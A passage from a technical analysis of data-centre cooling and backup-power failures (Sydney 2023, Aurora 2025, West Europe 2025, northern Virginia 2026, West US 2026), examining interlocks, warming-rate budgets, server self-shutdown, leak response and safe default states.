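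The spray at Prineville was at maximum while the dampers were closed. Full spray cools well when plenty of dry outside air is coming in, but it makes a closed hall wet. A definition of maximum cooling therefore has to specify the combined settings of every damper, fan, valve and spray, because the plant may never reach "everything to maximum" if one of them is stuck.

Even a plant that responds perfectly may need different settings in different weather. Veerendra Mulay, a Facebook engineer, divides the outdoor conditions at Prineville into eight ranges. In four of them the dampers open fully to the outside. In cold, dry air they mix in warm return air, and in two humid ranges they do the same to keep the air reaching the servers at or below 65% relative humidity. If the outside air is full of smoke or dust, they shut. A fixed default of full outside air would therefore break the plant's own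 rules in half of the ranges. A designer would still want to know how many hours a year each range occurs and how much harm a few hours outside the rules would do.

Facebook revised the minimum damper setting so that the dampers would no longer close completely. This prevents a repeat of the 2011 incident but conflicts with the rule that dampers should close when there is smoke. While the controls work, a smoke signal can override the minimum setting. If they fail, any default position risks either letting in smoke or recirculating hot air, unless a separate smoke detector can close the dampers without them.

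Facebook also made the servers more tolerant of moisture by adding a protective coating to parts of the power supplies' circuit boards. In June 2012 a severe thunderstorm brought condensation back into the hall, and Mulay reports that the coated power supplies ran without interruption. Tougher hardware is a useful alternative to better controls because it gives the designer more safe states.

How long the hall stays in this state also matters. *Environmental Conditions and Disk Reliability in Free-Cooled Datacenters* (2016) uses data from nine very large data centres and finds that relative humidity seems to be the dominant environmental influence on component failures. Disks fail significantly more often at high humidity because their controllers or adaptors malfunction. These failure rates come from ordinary operation, so they are only a weak argument against a few humid hours in an emergency,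 but a much stronger one against leaving the hall in that state for weeks while someone waits for a spare part.

In winter the same default can cause frost. Outside air below freezing can freeze the water in a coil or spray nozzle, and a burst coil adds a leak to the controls failure. In a liquid-cooled hall, moisture can condense on the pipes inside the servers if the coolant gets too cold.

Evaporative cooling also needs water for as long as the safe state lasts. Facebook's *Designing a Very Efficient Data Center* puts Prineville's water use at 0.31 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a hall with 10 megawatts of computers would use about 3,100 litres an hour, so a 50,000-litre tank would last around 16 hours without a mains supply. Spraying at 100% would probably empty it sooner.

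Maximum cooling requires power, so a power failure can make it impossible. In an outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud in Japan, a UPS failure interrupted power to all the air handlers, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Data Center Cooling Outage Disrupts Azure Cloud in Japan*. No default setting in a fan controller could have kept them running.

When a data centre is running on generators, the size of the jump to maximum cooling matters. A fan's power consumption rises with the cube of its speed, so going from 80% to full speed nearly doubles it, while going from 60% multiplies it by more than four and a half. A learned controller that runs the fans slowly therefore causes a bigger jump when it fails, and a default like Amazon's can make most of a building jump at once. If the generators can carry that jump only with load shedding, the load-shedding signal needs a route that avoids the failed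 PLCs.

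## Sydney 2023 and Aurora 2025: people on site cannot restore cooling in time

On 30 August 2023, lightning struck electrical infrastructure 18 miles from a group of Microsoft data centres in Sydney. The grid voltage dipped briefly, and chillers across the site stopped. Unlike the operators in Tokyo, Microsoft's staff could still control the equipment by going up to the roof and restarting each chiller by hand. This seems to have worked for most of the stopped chillers, but by the time staff reached the last five, the water was too warm for a restart. In November 2025, at Aurora near Chicago, trading on one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges halted more than 16 hours after the first warning of a cooling problem. The accounts of both outages describe conventional equipment and mention no learned controller, but the outages still show how far a designer can rely on the human override.

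### Five chillers or thirteen

Some reports of the Sydney outage count failed chillers across the whole site, and others count only those serving the two halls that overheated. Michael Hughes, a Microsoft vice president for data-centre operations, said 20 chillers were in a fault state, according to Data Center Dynamics. Thirteen of them needed a manual restart. The two halls shared seven chillers, five running and two on standby, and needed at least four. All five running chillers stopped, and only one of the standby units worked, according to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus when Azure went*. The five that stopped were among the 13, and the staff happened to reach them last.

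Engineers call this arrangement N+2, meaning two spare units beyond the number in use. The spares would have covered one or two independent breakdowns, but the voltage dip hit every running chiller at once. The automatic restart should have been routine, but it failed because the pumps never received the run signal from the chillers. Microsoft asked the manufacturer to find out why.

Most of the times below come from Microsoft's preliminary review, as listed in Brent Ozar Unlimited's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours*, and from Microsoft's final review, as quoted by Data Center Dynamics. The time when staff reached the roof is less certain because it comes from a vendor's blog post, DiskMFR's *3 Engineers Fight Server Crisis*.

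| UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:41 | The grid voltage dips (early evening in Sydney) |
| 08:43 | The five chillers for the two halls fail to restart |
| About 09:40 | Staff reach the chillers on the roof |
| 10:30 | Monitoring software reports failures in storage and databases |
| 11:15 | Repeated attempts to restart the five chillers have failed |
| 11:34 | Staff begin to shut down everything still running in the two halls |
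| 12:12 | The chillers are running again |
| 13:30 | Hall temperatures are back within limits |
| 15:10 | All the computing equipment has power again |

### Chillers that need cool water to start

The chillers had an interlock, a built-in rule that blocks an action unless a condition holds. It prevented a restart while the chilled water was above a certain temperature, because water that warm could damage the machine. The interlock worked as designed, but staff needed the chillers running to bring the water below that temperature.

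In Sydney, shutting down the servers was necessary to restore the cooling, although people usually think of load shedding as a way to protect servers until cooling returns. Some servers and storage had already shut down automatically as the halls warmed, and at 11:34 staff began shutting down the rest remotely. The water then cooled below the limit, and the chillers were running 38 minutes later. The one working standby chiller probably did much of that cooling.

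Even a perfect control system could not have reached a safe state defined as "all chillers at full output" here. A designer therefore has to list every interlock between the plant and its safe state, and check that each would still permit the action needed after the plant has been out of control for a while. The problem is not unique to Microsoft. Ron Davis, who heads digital infrastructure operations at the Uptime Institute, told Data Center Dynamics about another incident in which redundant equipment failed to take over and the water quickly became too warm for any chiller to start.

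A learned controller could make the trap close sooner. Chillers use less energy when they make warmer water, so an optimiser tends to raise the water temperature when it can. Suppose the interlock blocks a restart above 25 °C. Water that starts at 10 °C can warm by 15 degrees before then, but water that starts at 15 °C can warm by only 10, which takes away a third of the time. (Microsoft's actual limit may be quite different.)

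The shutdown came too late to prevent heat damage to part of the storage, and technicians had to remove and refit components one by one to find the faulty ones, iTnews reported. Microsoft then found that it had no well-tested tools for moving databases out of a damaged cluster that held more than 250,000 of them. Most services were back by 22:40, but the last took until 3 September.

According to Control Global's *Microsoft Australian East Data Center control system cyber incident* (2023), Microsoft said afterwards that it was improving its reporting of chilled-water temperature so that staff could decide sooner whether to move work elsewhere or shut down. Water temperature is a good trigger because the interlock depends on it. If staff shed load while the water is still a few degrees below the limit, they can keep the option of restarting the chillers. By the time the servers give warnings,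 it may be too late to restart the chillers.

### How fast a hall warms

A simple heat balance gives a rough time budget:

rate of warming = (heat produced − heat removed) / heat capacity

The heat capacity is the energy needed to warm the hall's air, equipment and cooling water by one degree. Take a hall whose computers draw 1 megawatt (MW) and whose contents store 50 megajoules (MJ) per degree, about as much as 12 tonnes of water. One megawatt is 60 MJ a minute, so after a total loss of cooling the hall warms by

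60 / 50 = 1.2 °C per minute

Halving the computers' load cuts the warming rate from 1.2 °C to 0.6 °C per minute. If the air entering the servers starts at 22 °C and the limit is 27 °C, it reaches the limit in about four minutes at full load and eight at half load.

Load shedding helps more when some cooling is left. In the right-hand column below, the same hall keeps a quarter of the cooling it needs at full load, roughly as Sydney's two halls did with one of four chillers running.

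| Computer load | Warming with no cooling | Warming with 0.25 MW of cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 1.2 °C per minute | 0.9 °C per minute |
| 0.5 MW | 0.6 °C per minute | 0.3 °C per minute |
| 0.25 MW | 0.3 °C per minute | Steady |
| Off | Steady | Cools by 0.3 °C per minute |

Halving the load now cuts the warming by two-thirds, and a hall at quarter load can run indefinitely. If Sydney's halls resembled this one, cutting their load to a quarter soon after 08:43 might have kept the water below the interlock's limit and part of the service running. But staff would have had to switch off three-quarters of the computers within minutes of a voltage dip, when they had good reason to expect the chillers to restart.

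The bottom row of the table matters most for recovery. With no cooling, a shutdown stops the warming, but the hall then cools only as fast as heat leaks out through the building. If every chiller had locked out in Sydney, the water might have stayed too warm for hours. With a quarter of the cooling left, the illustrative hall cools by ten degrees in just over half an hour.

The air in the hall heats up first and the walls last, but the formula treats everything as warming together. In the first few minutes, the air entering the servers can therefore warm faster than the formula predicts. ASHRAE's time constant for air-cooled servers is 5 to 10 minutes, which is similar to the timescale in the example, where the hall would warm by 6 to 12 degrees in that time.

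Sydney's halls clearly warmed much more slowly than 1.2 °C a minute, which would have made them about 130 degrees hotter by the time of the 10:30 alerts. If they were 20 degrees hotter by then, the average rate was under 0.2 °C a minute. The standby chiller, a large volume of water in the pipes and a light evening load could each explain part of the difference. So a designer shouldn't take a warming rate from a textbook example, or from Sydney, when staff could measure it by briefly turning down the cooling in their own hall.

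Liquid-cooled chips are at the other extreme. If the chips in ASHRAE's 30-second measurements warmed by 30 degrees before they throttled, the rate was 60 °C a minute, or 50 times that of the illustrative hall. A 1,000-watt chip with the same heat capacity as those 160-watt servers would warm by the same amount in

30 × 160 / 1,000 = 4.8 seconds

A bigger chip usually has a bigger cold plate, so the real time is probably somewhat longer. Halving the load would still gain only about five seconds. Shedding load by hand is too slow to help, so a liquid-cooled rack needs an automatic response built into the computers.

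In halls that heat up more slowly, people still often shed load themselves. Slides from Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025) describe a UPS failure that stopped all the chillers and water pumps for the laboratory's data centre. The problem became apparent when the diesel generators started, and staff began shutting down computers to reduce the heat. On 20 November 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave reported a cooling problem at one of its sites and powered down some of its computers for the same reason, according to outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026).

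### More staff or a better restart order

In its preliminary review, Microsoft called the night team "insufficient" to restart the chillers in time on such a large campus, and it temporarily raised the team from three people to seven. In its final review, however, Microsoft concluded that the original team would have been enough if it had restarted the chillers in order of load. Hughes added that the figure of three covered only the people available to reset chillers, and that other operations staff were also on site.

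The staff had gone from one data centre to the next, restarting chillers as they came to them. The order matters because it determines how long the critical chillers wait. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one crew needs eight minutes per chiller and restarts eight others before the five critical ones. It would start on the critical ones after 64 minutes. A second crew working alongside would cut that wait to 32 minutes, while a single crew that began with the critical chillers would eliminate it.

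Microsoft's later view that a better restart order would have helped is plausible, since manual restarts apparently worked on the first eight chillers the staff reached. But it is hard to test, because the staff took about an hour to reach the roof, and the order would not have mattered if the water serving the two halls was already near the limit by then. Microsoft also had an interest in showing that it had enough staff. The restart order was probably the easiest thing to fix, but the hour before anyone touched a chiller deserves as much attention.

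Restarting cooling in the most heavily loaded halls first is a good approximation to a more general rule, which is to start with the hall that will reach its temperature limit soonest. If walking times are short and every restart takes equally long, following that rule minimises the worst overrun. A heavily loaded hall usually reaches its limit first, but a lightly loaded one with no working chiller could reach it sooner than a busy one that still has some cooling. To use the rule, the crew needs to know the temperatures and loads, which operators in Tokyo couldn't see because their control system was down. A paper list worked out in advance for a typical evening would be a simple backup.

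Hughes wanted to take people out of the restart altogether. According to Data Center Dynamics, he argued that a company should never send staff to fix a problem that software can fix. Microsoft has since updated its chiller management system so that the chillers should restart automatically. This would be far quicker than sending someone to the roof, but the human override exists for cases in which automatic restart fails, as it did here. If the new software also fails, staff will still have to go to the roof and deal with the same interlock, perhaps with less practice.

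John Booth, a data-centre consultant, instead saw a basic design flaw, and told Data Center Dynamics that the dip should have started the backup generators. But a voltage dip is usually over well before generators can supply power. By then the chillers would already have tripped, and the grid was probably supplying good power again anyway. Booth's stronger suggestion was that operators should test all their systems together, including a chiller failure and the recovery from it. A full rehearsal in Sydney could have shown how long the walk and the restarts took, and perhaps revealed the interlock as well.

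Before counting a person as a protection, then, a designer can add up the times:

time to notice + time to decide + time to reach the equipment + time to act + time for the plant to respond

In Sydney, the total time needed to restart the chillers did not fit within the time budget. The same staff could also shut down servers remotely, without walking to the roof, and this worked once they decided to do it. The decision was the slowest step in the remote shutdown, coming almost three hours after the dip and 19 minutes after the log recorded that the restarts had failed. It therefore makes sense to assess each task separately rather than give "operator intervention" a single rating.

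### Aurora: the people were part of the fault

CME Group runs futures and options markets from rented space in a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, which it sold to the operator CyrusOne in 2016. On 26 November 2025, as freezing weather approached, staff and contractors switched the cooling towers to cold-weather mode. They didn't follow the standard procedure for draining the towers, and the cooling system became overloaded, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025).

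CyrusOne first told its clients of a problem at 4:19 the next morning, Central time (Bloomberg, *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened*, 2025). CME announced a trading halt at 8:41 that evening, and its markets stayed down for more than ten hours. The temperature inside passed 100 °F (38 °C) despite the cold weather (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb*, 2025). The site never lost power, so the servers could keep producing heat.

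CyrusOne's statement doesn't explain how undrained towers overloaded the cooling. The most likely explanation is ice, because water left in a tower can freeze and block the flow of water or air. The chillers then cannot get rid of their heat, however many there are. De Wet (2025), in *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market*, reports that Aurora had the same level of redundancy as Sydney, and it helped no more than it had there. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* makes the general point that spare chillers offer limited protection against a fault in something they share, such as the condenser water or an operating procedure. CyrusOne also advertised free cooling below 30 °F, when cold weather takes the place of the chillers. If free cooling used the same towers, as it commonly does, the fault would have disabled it too.

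The human override then made things worse. CME said that the first repair attempts eventually led several chillers to fail. A confidential report on the outage also found that the early repairs did harm, according to a Bloomberg account carried by Carrier Management, so the claim does not rest only on a tenant with reasons to blame its landlord. The people who were supposed to correct the fault worked for the same operation as those who had caused it, and quite possibly shared their mistaken idea of how the towers should run. A safety analysis that counts operators as an independent protection would miss this common-cause failure, in which the shared part is the team's understanding of the plant.

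Industry executives told Bloomberg that Aurora lacked basic automatic temperature controls and automation that could override human mistakes. The plant was about 20 years old. In Sydney, by contrast, the automation failed and the people were too slow. Bloomberg also reported that CyrusOne outsources facility operations at about 50 North American sites, and that some potential tenants went elsewhere partly because they wanted more of the operator's own staff on hand in an emergency. Their concern doesn't show that outsourcing contributed to the Aurora outage.

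### The backup site that CME did not use

CME had a backup data centre near New York but decided not to move there because its information suggested a short outage. Moving was also complicated, and many trading firms keep their own computers at or near Aurora so that their orders arrive sooner. Insurance Journal explains that exchanges tend to keep the system that matches buyers with sellers in one place, partly to save the cost of connecting several sites. A hurried move could have left many traders unable to connect.

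Operators can keep predicting that a repair will come "soon" indefinitely. CME kept telling clients that the problem would be fixed in the "near term", Doherty and colleagues reported. If moving takes two hours and the repair always seems one hour away, waiting always looks better than moving, so the exchange waits for as long as the outage lasts.

A time limit set in advance would have forced the decision that the forecasts kept postponing. One well-known rule, from the ski-rental problem in computer science, is to wait only as long as the move itself would take, and then move whatever the forecast. If the move takes two hours, an outage shorter than that ends before the move begins. A longer one keeps customers waiting for four hours, which is twice as long as an immediate move would have taken but well under the ten hours that CME's customers endured. The rule leaves out the risks of moving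 and how bad the backup site is for traders, and CME might reasonably choose a longer limit because of them.

The limit could also have started earlier. US markets were closed for Thanksgiving when CyrusOne sent its first warning, so CME might have been able to prepare the backup site during the day without interrupting much trading. That depends on how clear the warning was, since a vague notice about technical problems would hardly justify moving an exchange. CME could have worked out its own deadline from a notice that gave the water temperature, how fast it was rising and the temperature at which the chillers would stop.

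CyrusOne responded to the outage with new cold-weather procedures, more engineers on site, more training and extra redundancy in the cooling. These changes should make another failure less likely and help staff repair one faster. Even with more engineers and chillers, an operator still has to decide when the people on site should stop trying to repair the cooling and start shutting down servers, and who has the authority to order the shutdown.

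## West Europe 2025 and Virginia 2026: servers shut themselves down

Chips and servers have built-in protections that automatically slow them or switch them off when they overheat. These protections acted in Microsoft's West Europe region on 5 November 2025 and in Amazon's northern Virginia region on 7 May 2026. They probably saved most of the hardware, but services were down for much of a day. Both companies describe cooling failures, and neither blames a learned controller.

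### Protections inside the chip and the server

A processor has temperature sensors on the chip. At one threshold, the chip lowers its clock speed, which reduces its power draw and therefore its heat. At a higher threshold, it signals the power circuits on its board to cut the supply.

The status tool nvidia-smi lists the temperature thresholds of NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI accelerator, typically relative to the chip's maximum operating temperature. The H100 slows its clock at 2 °C above that maximum and shuts off at 8 °C above it. For the older A100, the tool lists a maximum of 85 °C, a slowdown at 89 °C and a shutdown at 92 °C.

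These gaps are small. A liquid-cooled chip that loses its coolant flow can warm by about a degree a second. At that rate, an H100 would go from slowdown to shutdown in roughly six seconds, though in practice it would take longer because the slowdown reduces the heat. If some coolant is still moving, the chip's temperature may settle between the two thresholds, and the chip may keep working slowly.

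Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that monitors temperatures, fans and power supplies. It can speed up the fans, warn the operating system or shut the server down. A building management system or a person can also switch off a whole room.

| Step | What must work | What happens to the work |
|---|---|---|
| The chip slows down | The chip | It continues, more slowly |
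| The chip cuts its power | The chip and the power circuits on its board | It stops at once |
| The server's firmware shuts it down | The management controller and its sensors | It can stop cleanly if the operating system responds in time |
| The building management system switches off a room | That system, its sensors and its link to the power equipment | It stops cleanly only if the servers get a warning |
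| Staff shut servers down remotely | People, the network and the management software | It can stop cleanly if there is time |

The first two steps need no operating system, network or person, and the third needs only firmware inside the server. All three would still work if a fault disabled the learned controller, its fallback and every PLC in the building. In Tokyo, the locked PLCs could stop the air handlers but could not prevent the servers from switching off.

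The slowdown can, however, hide a cooling problem from a learned controller. Suppose an agent reduces the coolant flow to save energy, and the chips slow down in response. They then give off less heat, so the returning coolant stays within its temperature limit. If the agent receives only coolant temperature and energy use as inputs, the low flow appears successful, and the agent may learn to repeat it. Giving the agent slowdown data from the chips would expose the problem.

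### West Europe, 5 November 2025

The West Europe outage began much like Sydney's, with a sag in the power supply. All the cooling units went offline, the temperature rose, and the computer clusters' built-in safety mechanisms triggered, according to the Microsoft status report quoted in w.media's *‘Thermal Event’ at Microsoft Azure data center causes an outage* (2025). The quoted sentence attributes the sag to a "thermal event", but the reverse is much more likely. Voltage dips often trip cooling equipment, and a hot room has no obvious way to cause one.

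Customers noticed problems from about 17:00 UTC. IsDown's *Thermal event in West Europe region* (2025) reproduces a notice from Microsoft saying that several storage scale units had gone offline in one availability zone. A storage scale unit is a large group of storage servers that Microsoft runs as a single system. The outage disrupted virtual machines and databases that kept their data on those units, and Microsoft warned that resources in other zones that depended on them might also be affected. The Dutch national rail operator reported delays.

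*Platform Degradition* (2025), the status page of Metallic, an affected service, noted at 02:03 UTC that Microsoft had reported one storage unit back in service. By 06:58, almost 14 hours after the incident began, Microsoft had confirmed that all the storage units were back.

Microsoft's explanation suggests that the servers shut down automatically, without an order from staff. w.media mentions no damaged hardware or lost data, so the main loss seems to have been service. The hall's time budget is harder to judge because the 17:00 start marks the first effect on customers, and the sag must have come some time before that.

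An earlier Azure outage helps explain why recovery can take much longer than the overheating. A fire-suppression system released its gas by accident, and staff had the air handlers running again 35 minutes later. But one storage scale unit and the services that depended on it did not fully recover until seven hours after the release, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Says Azure Outage Caused by Accidental Fire-Suppression Gas Release*. Some servers and storage units had not shut down in a controlled way, and engineers needed extra time to troubleshoot them.

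Some machines in that outage rebooted instead of shutting down. A server that restarts in a hot hall heats it again and may overheat and stop a second time. Self-shutdown is a safe state only if the server stays off until a person or an automated system has confirmed that the cooling works.

### Northern Virginia, 7 and 8 May 2026

Pingoru's *Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2)* (2026) preserves the updates that AWS posted while one of its Virginia data centres overheated. The times below are Pacific, as in most of those updates; Virginia was three hours ahead.

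| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May, 16:20 | Virtual servers and storage volumes start to fail |
| 17:06 | AWS shifts traffic for most of its services to other availability zones |
| 17:25 | AWS posts its first notice |
| 21:12 | Some of the affected equipment has power again |
| 8 May, 13:50 | Cooling capacity is back to its earlier level |
| 20:04 | AWS closes the incident, with a small number of servers and volumes still impaired |

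AWS did not explain in these updates why the cooling had failed. The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia* noted that equipment, outdoor conditions or both could have been responsible. It also suggested that new AI computers, which are denser and run hotter than older ones, might have contributed, but had no evidence of this.

AWS's updates also don't fully establish what switched the servers off. In one, AWS wrote that servers shut down automatically when they exceeded their temperature thresholds, and in four others it blamed a loss of power during the overheating. These may be the same thing, but AWS also wrote about restoring power to infrastructure and bringing racks back online, so circuit breakers or staff may have cut off whole racks as well. A server that loses its power supply has no chance to stop cleanly, as it might if its firmware shut it down.

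Shutting down protected the servers, but they could not restart until there was enough cooling. That took 21 and a half hours, and AWS brought the racks back in phases so that their heat would not exceed the cooling capacity. At 03:54 on 8 May, AWS expected full recovery to take "several hours", and it gave the same estimate at 16:00.

CME's customers had faced similarly optimistic forecasts, but AWS gave its customers better advice. Within two and a half hours of the first failures, it recommended using other zones. Customers who needed their data immediately could restore it from snapshots, which are copies of a storage volume at a given moment. They would be missing anything written since their last snapshot, at least until the original volume came back.

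The exchange company Coinbase had problems for about seven hours, according to CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’*. Some effects lasted much longer. On 12 May, the data-streaming company Confluent reported in *Elevated error rates and latency on produce and consume operations* (2026) that some of its customers in the affected zone still had connection problems.

### Shutdowns ordered by buildings and by people

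In other outages, something outside the server triggered the shutdown. At the University of Cambridge in 2015, the air handlers were not on the UPS, so they stopped when the mains supply failed at 20:17. They restarted briefly before a second power event stopped them again. Critical temperature alerts arrived at 20:49, and at 21:02 the building management system started a thermal shutdown of the UPS, according to the University of Cambridge's *Incident report west cambridge power issue 23 february 2015* (2015).

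Shutting down the UPS also stops equipment that has no thermal protection of its own. But this method needs a working building management system, which may well share a network or a PLC with the cooling that has just failed, so it works better as an addition to the servers' own protections than as a replacement for them.

Google's engineers have ordered shutdowns themselves. When several redundant cooling systems failed at once during a London heatwave, engineers spent the day trying to fix them before deciding to power down the affected zone at 6 pm, according to ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures*. In another Google outage, described on the blog of the vendor Everywan, engineers started to shut down servers, storage and network switches 3 hours and 31 minutes after an electrical fault. Four storage nodes had already failed. Cooling returned 70 minutes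 after the shutdown began, once staff had brought in a portable UPS to power the chillers' controllers.

People can shut machines down in a sensible order, but they may wait too long for a repair, as CME did. An automatic threshold removes the wait, but if it is the server's own last limit, there may be no time left to stop cleanly. It is better to start an orderly shutdown automatically at a lower temperature and keep the servers' built-in limits as a backup. The lower threshold will sometimes shut down a hall that would have recovered by itself, so whether it is worth using depends on how long the work takes to save and how often the cooling falters.

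### Leaks and stopped pumps

When a pump stops in a liquid-cooled rack, the chips heat up within seconds. Their built-in protections suit this failure well because the first sign of trouble is heat on the chip. A spare pump can prevent a shutdown if it starts within those few seconds and doesn't share a power supply or controller with the failed one.

Thermal self-shutdown offers little protection against a leak, because chips can stay cool while water drips onto a circuit board. Their sensors may show nothing unusual until enough coolant has escaped to reduce the flow, or until the water causes a short circuit.

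NVIDIA uses separate leak sensors. For its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, it shows leak-sensing ropes above and around the racks and detection pans inside them. Its Mission Control software links the systems that run the computing work to the building management system, which operates the power circuits and cooling valves.

According to an AI-generated summary at the top of NVIDIA's November 2026 post, the response depends on where the leak is and how many devices it affects. Operators can start from templates for a single device, a rack, a row, a room or a building. Water in the pan under one server might then shut down only that server, while alarms along a row could shut down the whole row.

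The operator's policies determine whether the valve closes or the power is cut first. If the valve closes first, every chip downstream loses its coolant while still at full power, and the rack has only seconds before the chips' built-in protection starts. If the power is cut first, the chips stop producing heat, but the leak continues until the valve closes. Cutting the power and closing the valve a moment later is usually safer, but any unsaved work is lost.

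According to the same summary, Mission Control communicates with the building management system through MQTT, a protocol in which a central program called a broker passes messages between systems. If the broker, the network or Mission Control is down, a leak alarm may never reach the valve. The chips can still protect themselves from heat, and a circuit breaker may trip after a short circuit. A server's management controller or the building's own leak detectors might also respond, but only if somebody has set them up to do so without Mission Control.

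One tempting default is to close the valves whenever the building management system loses contact with Mission Control. Suppose that the software is down for 10 hours a year and that a row of racks has one leak a year. If the two are independent, a leak will start during a software outage about once in

8,760 / 10 = 876 years

Closing the valves by default would cut off the coolant to a healthy row in every outage, so leaving them open is clearly better under these assumptions. The assumption that leak alarms and losses of contact are independent is weak, because water that reaches a network switch could cause both at the same time.

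A local circuit from the leak sensor to the rack's breaker and valve would deal with that case without sending any messages. Its main drawback is that each false alarm stops a rack. Requiring a signal from two sensors would reduce false alarms, but it would also delay the response to a small leak that wets only one of them.

### Several copies in the same hot room

Self-shutdown nearly meets the definition of a safe state. The server turns off when a chip reaches its temperature limit, and it can stay off indefinitely. This protects the chip well, but unsaved work is lost, and stored data may become unreachable even if no disk is damaged.

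Storage systems usually keep several copies of the same data on different servers. Azure's locally redundant storage, for example, keeps three copies within one data centre. This works well when servers fail one at a time. If a fraction f of the servers is off, and the three copies are on servers chosen at random, the chance that all three are off is f³. The chance that at least two are off is

3f²(1 − f) + f³

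This second figure matters because many storage systems accept new data only when a majority of the copies can record it.

| Servers off | All three copies off | At least two copies off |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 97.2% |

Almost all the data is still readable with 10% of the servers off, but when half of them are off, an eighth of the data is unreachable and half can't be updated. Placing the copies in different racks helps when one rack fails, but much less when a whole hall overheats. A copy in another data centre with separate cooling would remain available, although keeping it up to date costs money and slows each write.

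The order in which servers shut down also matters. Servers that rely on their own temperature limits shut down in the order they overheat, regardless of what they store. Some storage systems respond to missing servers by making new copies of their data on the remaining ones, which adds work and heat to machines that may be about to shut down.

Operators can reduce this problem by setting the computing servers to shut down at a lower air temperature than the storage servers. Suppose storage produces a tenth of a hall's heat and a quarter of the cooling still works. Once the computing servers are off, the remaining cooling exceeds the remaining heat, so the hall cools down with every copy of the data still online. With no cooling, the hall would keep warming, but at a tenth of the original rate, which gives the storage servers time to finish writing and stop cleanly.

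## West US 2026 and northern Virginia 2024: switching to backup power

Batteries power a data hall's servers only until the generators take over, and that handover can fail. At a Microsoft data centre in the West US region on 7 February 2026, the generators started, but a control-system fault kept the servers from switching to them. In northern Virginia on 10 July 2024, many data centres switched to backup power at almost the same time, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand. The switching equipment appears to have been conventional in both cases, and the published accounts mention no learned controller.

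### Running on batteries

Backup power usually takes over in this order:

1. The UPS detects that the grid voltage has left its permitted range and switches the servers to batteries in less than a sixtieth of a second.
2. If the voltage recovers quickly, as it does after most brief faults, the UPS moves the servers back to the grid.
3. If the voltage stays low, the generators start.
4. A controller brings the generators into step with one another, because connecting alternating-current sources that are out of step can damage them.
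5. Switches connect the generators to the UPS, which stops drawing on its batteries.

UPS designs differ between sites. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, investigated the Virginia event. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes central UPS units of 2 to 5 MW and small ones of 3 to 4 kW in each rack. A third design, the diesel rotary UPS, stores energy in a spinning flywheel, which drives a generator until a diesel engine takes over.

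Battery operation meets the definition of a safe state for only a few minutes, because the batteries drain and the hall heats up, usually with the cooling off. The illustrative 1 MW hall from the Sydney example would reach its temperature limit in about four minutes, about six minutes before a ten-minute battery ran out. Capping the servers' power extends both times.

A state that expires needs another state to follow it. If the generators haven't connected by a set time, the servers should begin an orderly shutdown while the batteries can still see it through:

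latest start = battery time − time to stop cleanly − margin

If the battery lasts four minutes and stopping takes 90 seconds, the shutdown has to start two minutes after the grid fails to leave a 30-second margin. Generators normally connect within about a minute, so this trigger would cause few unnecessary shutdowns. It should check whether generator power is reaching the UPS, because generators can run without supplying power.

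### West US, 7 February 2026

The West US outage started when an on-site transformer failed shortly before midnight in California. The grid outside was still live, according to the review in Azure's status history (Azure, 2026). The generators started as designed, but what Azure calls a "cascading failure within a control system" blocked the automatic transfer to backup power.

| UTC | Event |
|---|---|
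| 7 February, 07:54 | The transformer fails and the batteries take over |
| 07:58 | Batteries start to run out, and customers lose service |
| 08:07 | Staff begin a coordinated investigation |
| 09:31 | 90% of the racks have generator power |
| 11:29 | All the racks have generator power |
| 12:15 | Storage starts to recover |
| 19:05 | Storage has recovered |
| 23:30 | The computing servers have recovered |
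| 8 February, 04:24 | All services are back |
| 9 February, 03:42 | The site returns to grid power |

The site had a live grid connection and running generators, but neither could supply the servers. Its designers had duplicated the power sources, but switching between them depended on a control system that could fail as a whole. Azure doesn't explain what the cascading failure was, or whether staff could have operated the switches by hand. They would have had about four minutes to do so, but the coordinated investigation began 13 minutes after the transformer failed.

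The most direct protection would be a second transfer circuit that avoids the control system, like the purge bypass Amazon built after its Tokyo outage. A timed shutdown could back it up. Azure mentions no orderly shutdown before the batteries ran out.

Amazon had already lost power in similar ways. In Ireland in August 2011, a utility transformer failed and a PLC did not finish connecting some of the generators, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2, Amazon EBS, and Amazon RDS Service Event*. In Sydney in June 2016, AWS's diesel rotary units drained their stored energy into the grid. The chiller failure described earlier was at a different company's site.

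| Outage | Why the generators did not supply the servers | Time to restore power |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2011 | A PLC did not complete the connection | 73 minutes, for the first of the disconnected generators |
| Sydney, 2016 | The rotary UPS units drained and shut down | 81 minutes |
| West US, 2026 | A control-system fault blocked the transfer | 97 minutes, for 90% of the racks |

In each case the staff needed more than an hour for a job that had to be done within minutes. The human override shortened these outages but could not have prevented them.

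AWS believed that the PLC in Ireland had stopped because it detected a large ground fault, meaning current leaking to earth. Staff then synchronised the generators by hand. AWS planned to add a backup PLC that would stay switched off and isolated until needed. Such a spare can't lock up along with the first one, the way the duplicated controller at Browns Ferry did. But if the spare runs the same program and the ground fault is still present when it starts, it may stop at the same step.

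The Sydney failure began with an unusual power cut in which the grid voltage sagged for a long time instead of disappearing. The breakers that should have isolated the rotary units opened too slowly to stop the grid from draining their flywheels. A routine test that disconnects the grid would probably not have revealed this problem, because a disconnected grid can't drain the flywheels. AWS added more breakers to isolate the units faster.

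### Getting back to normal

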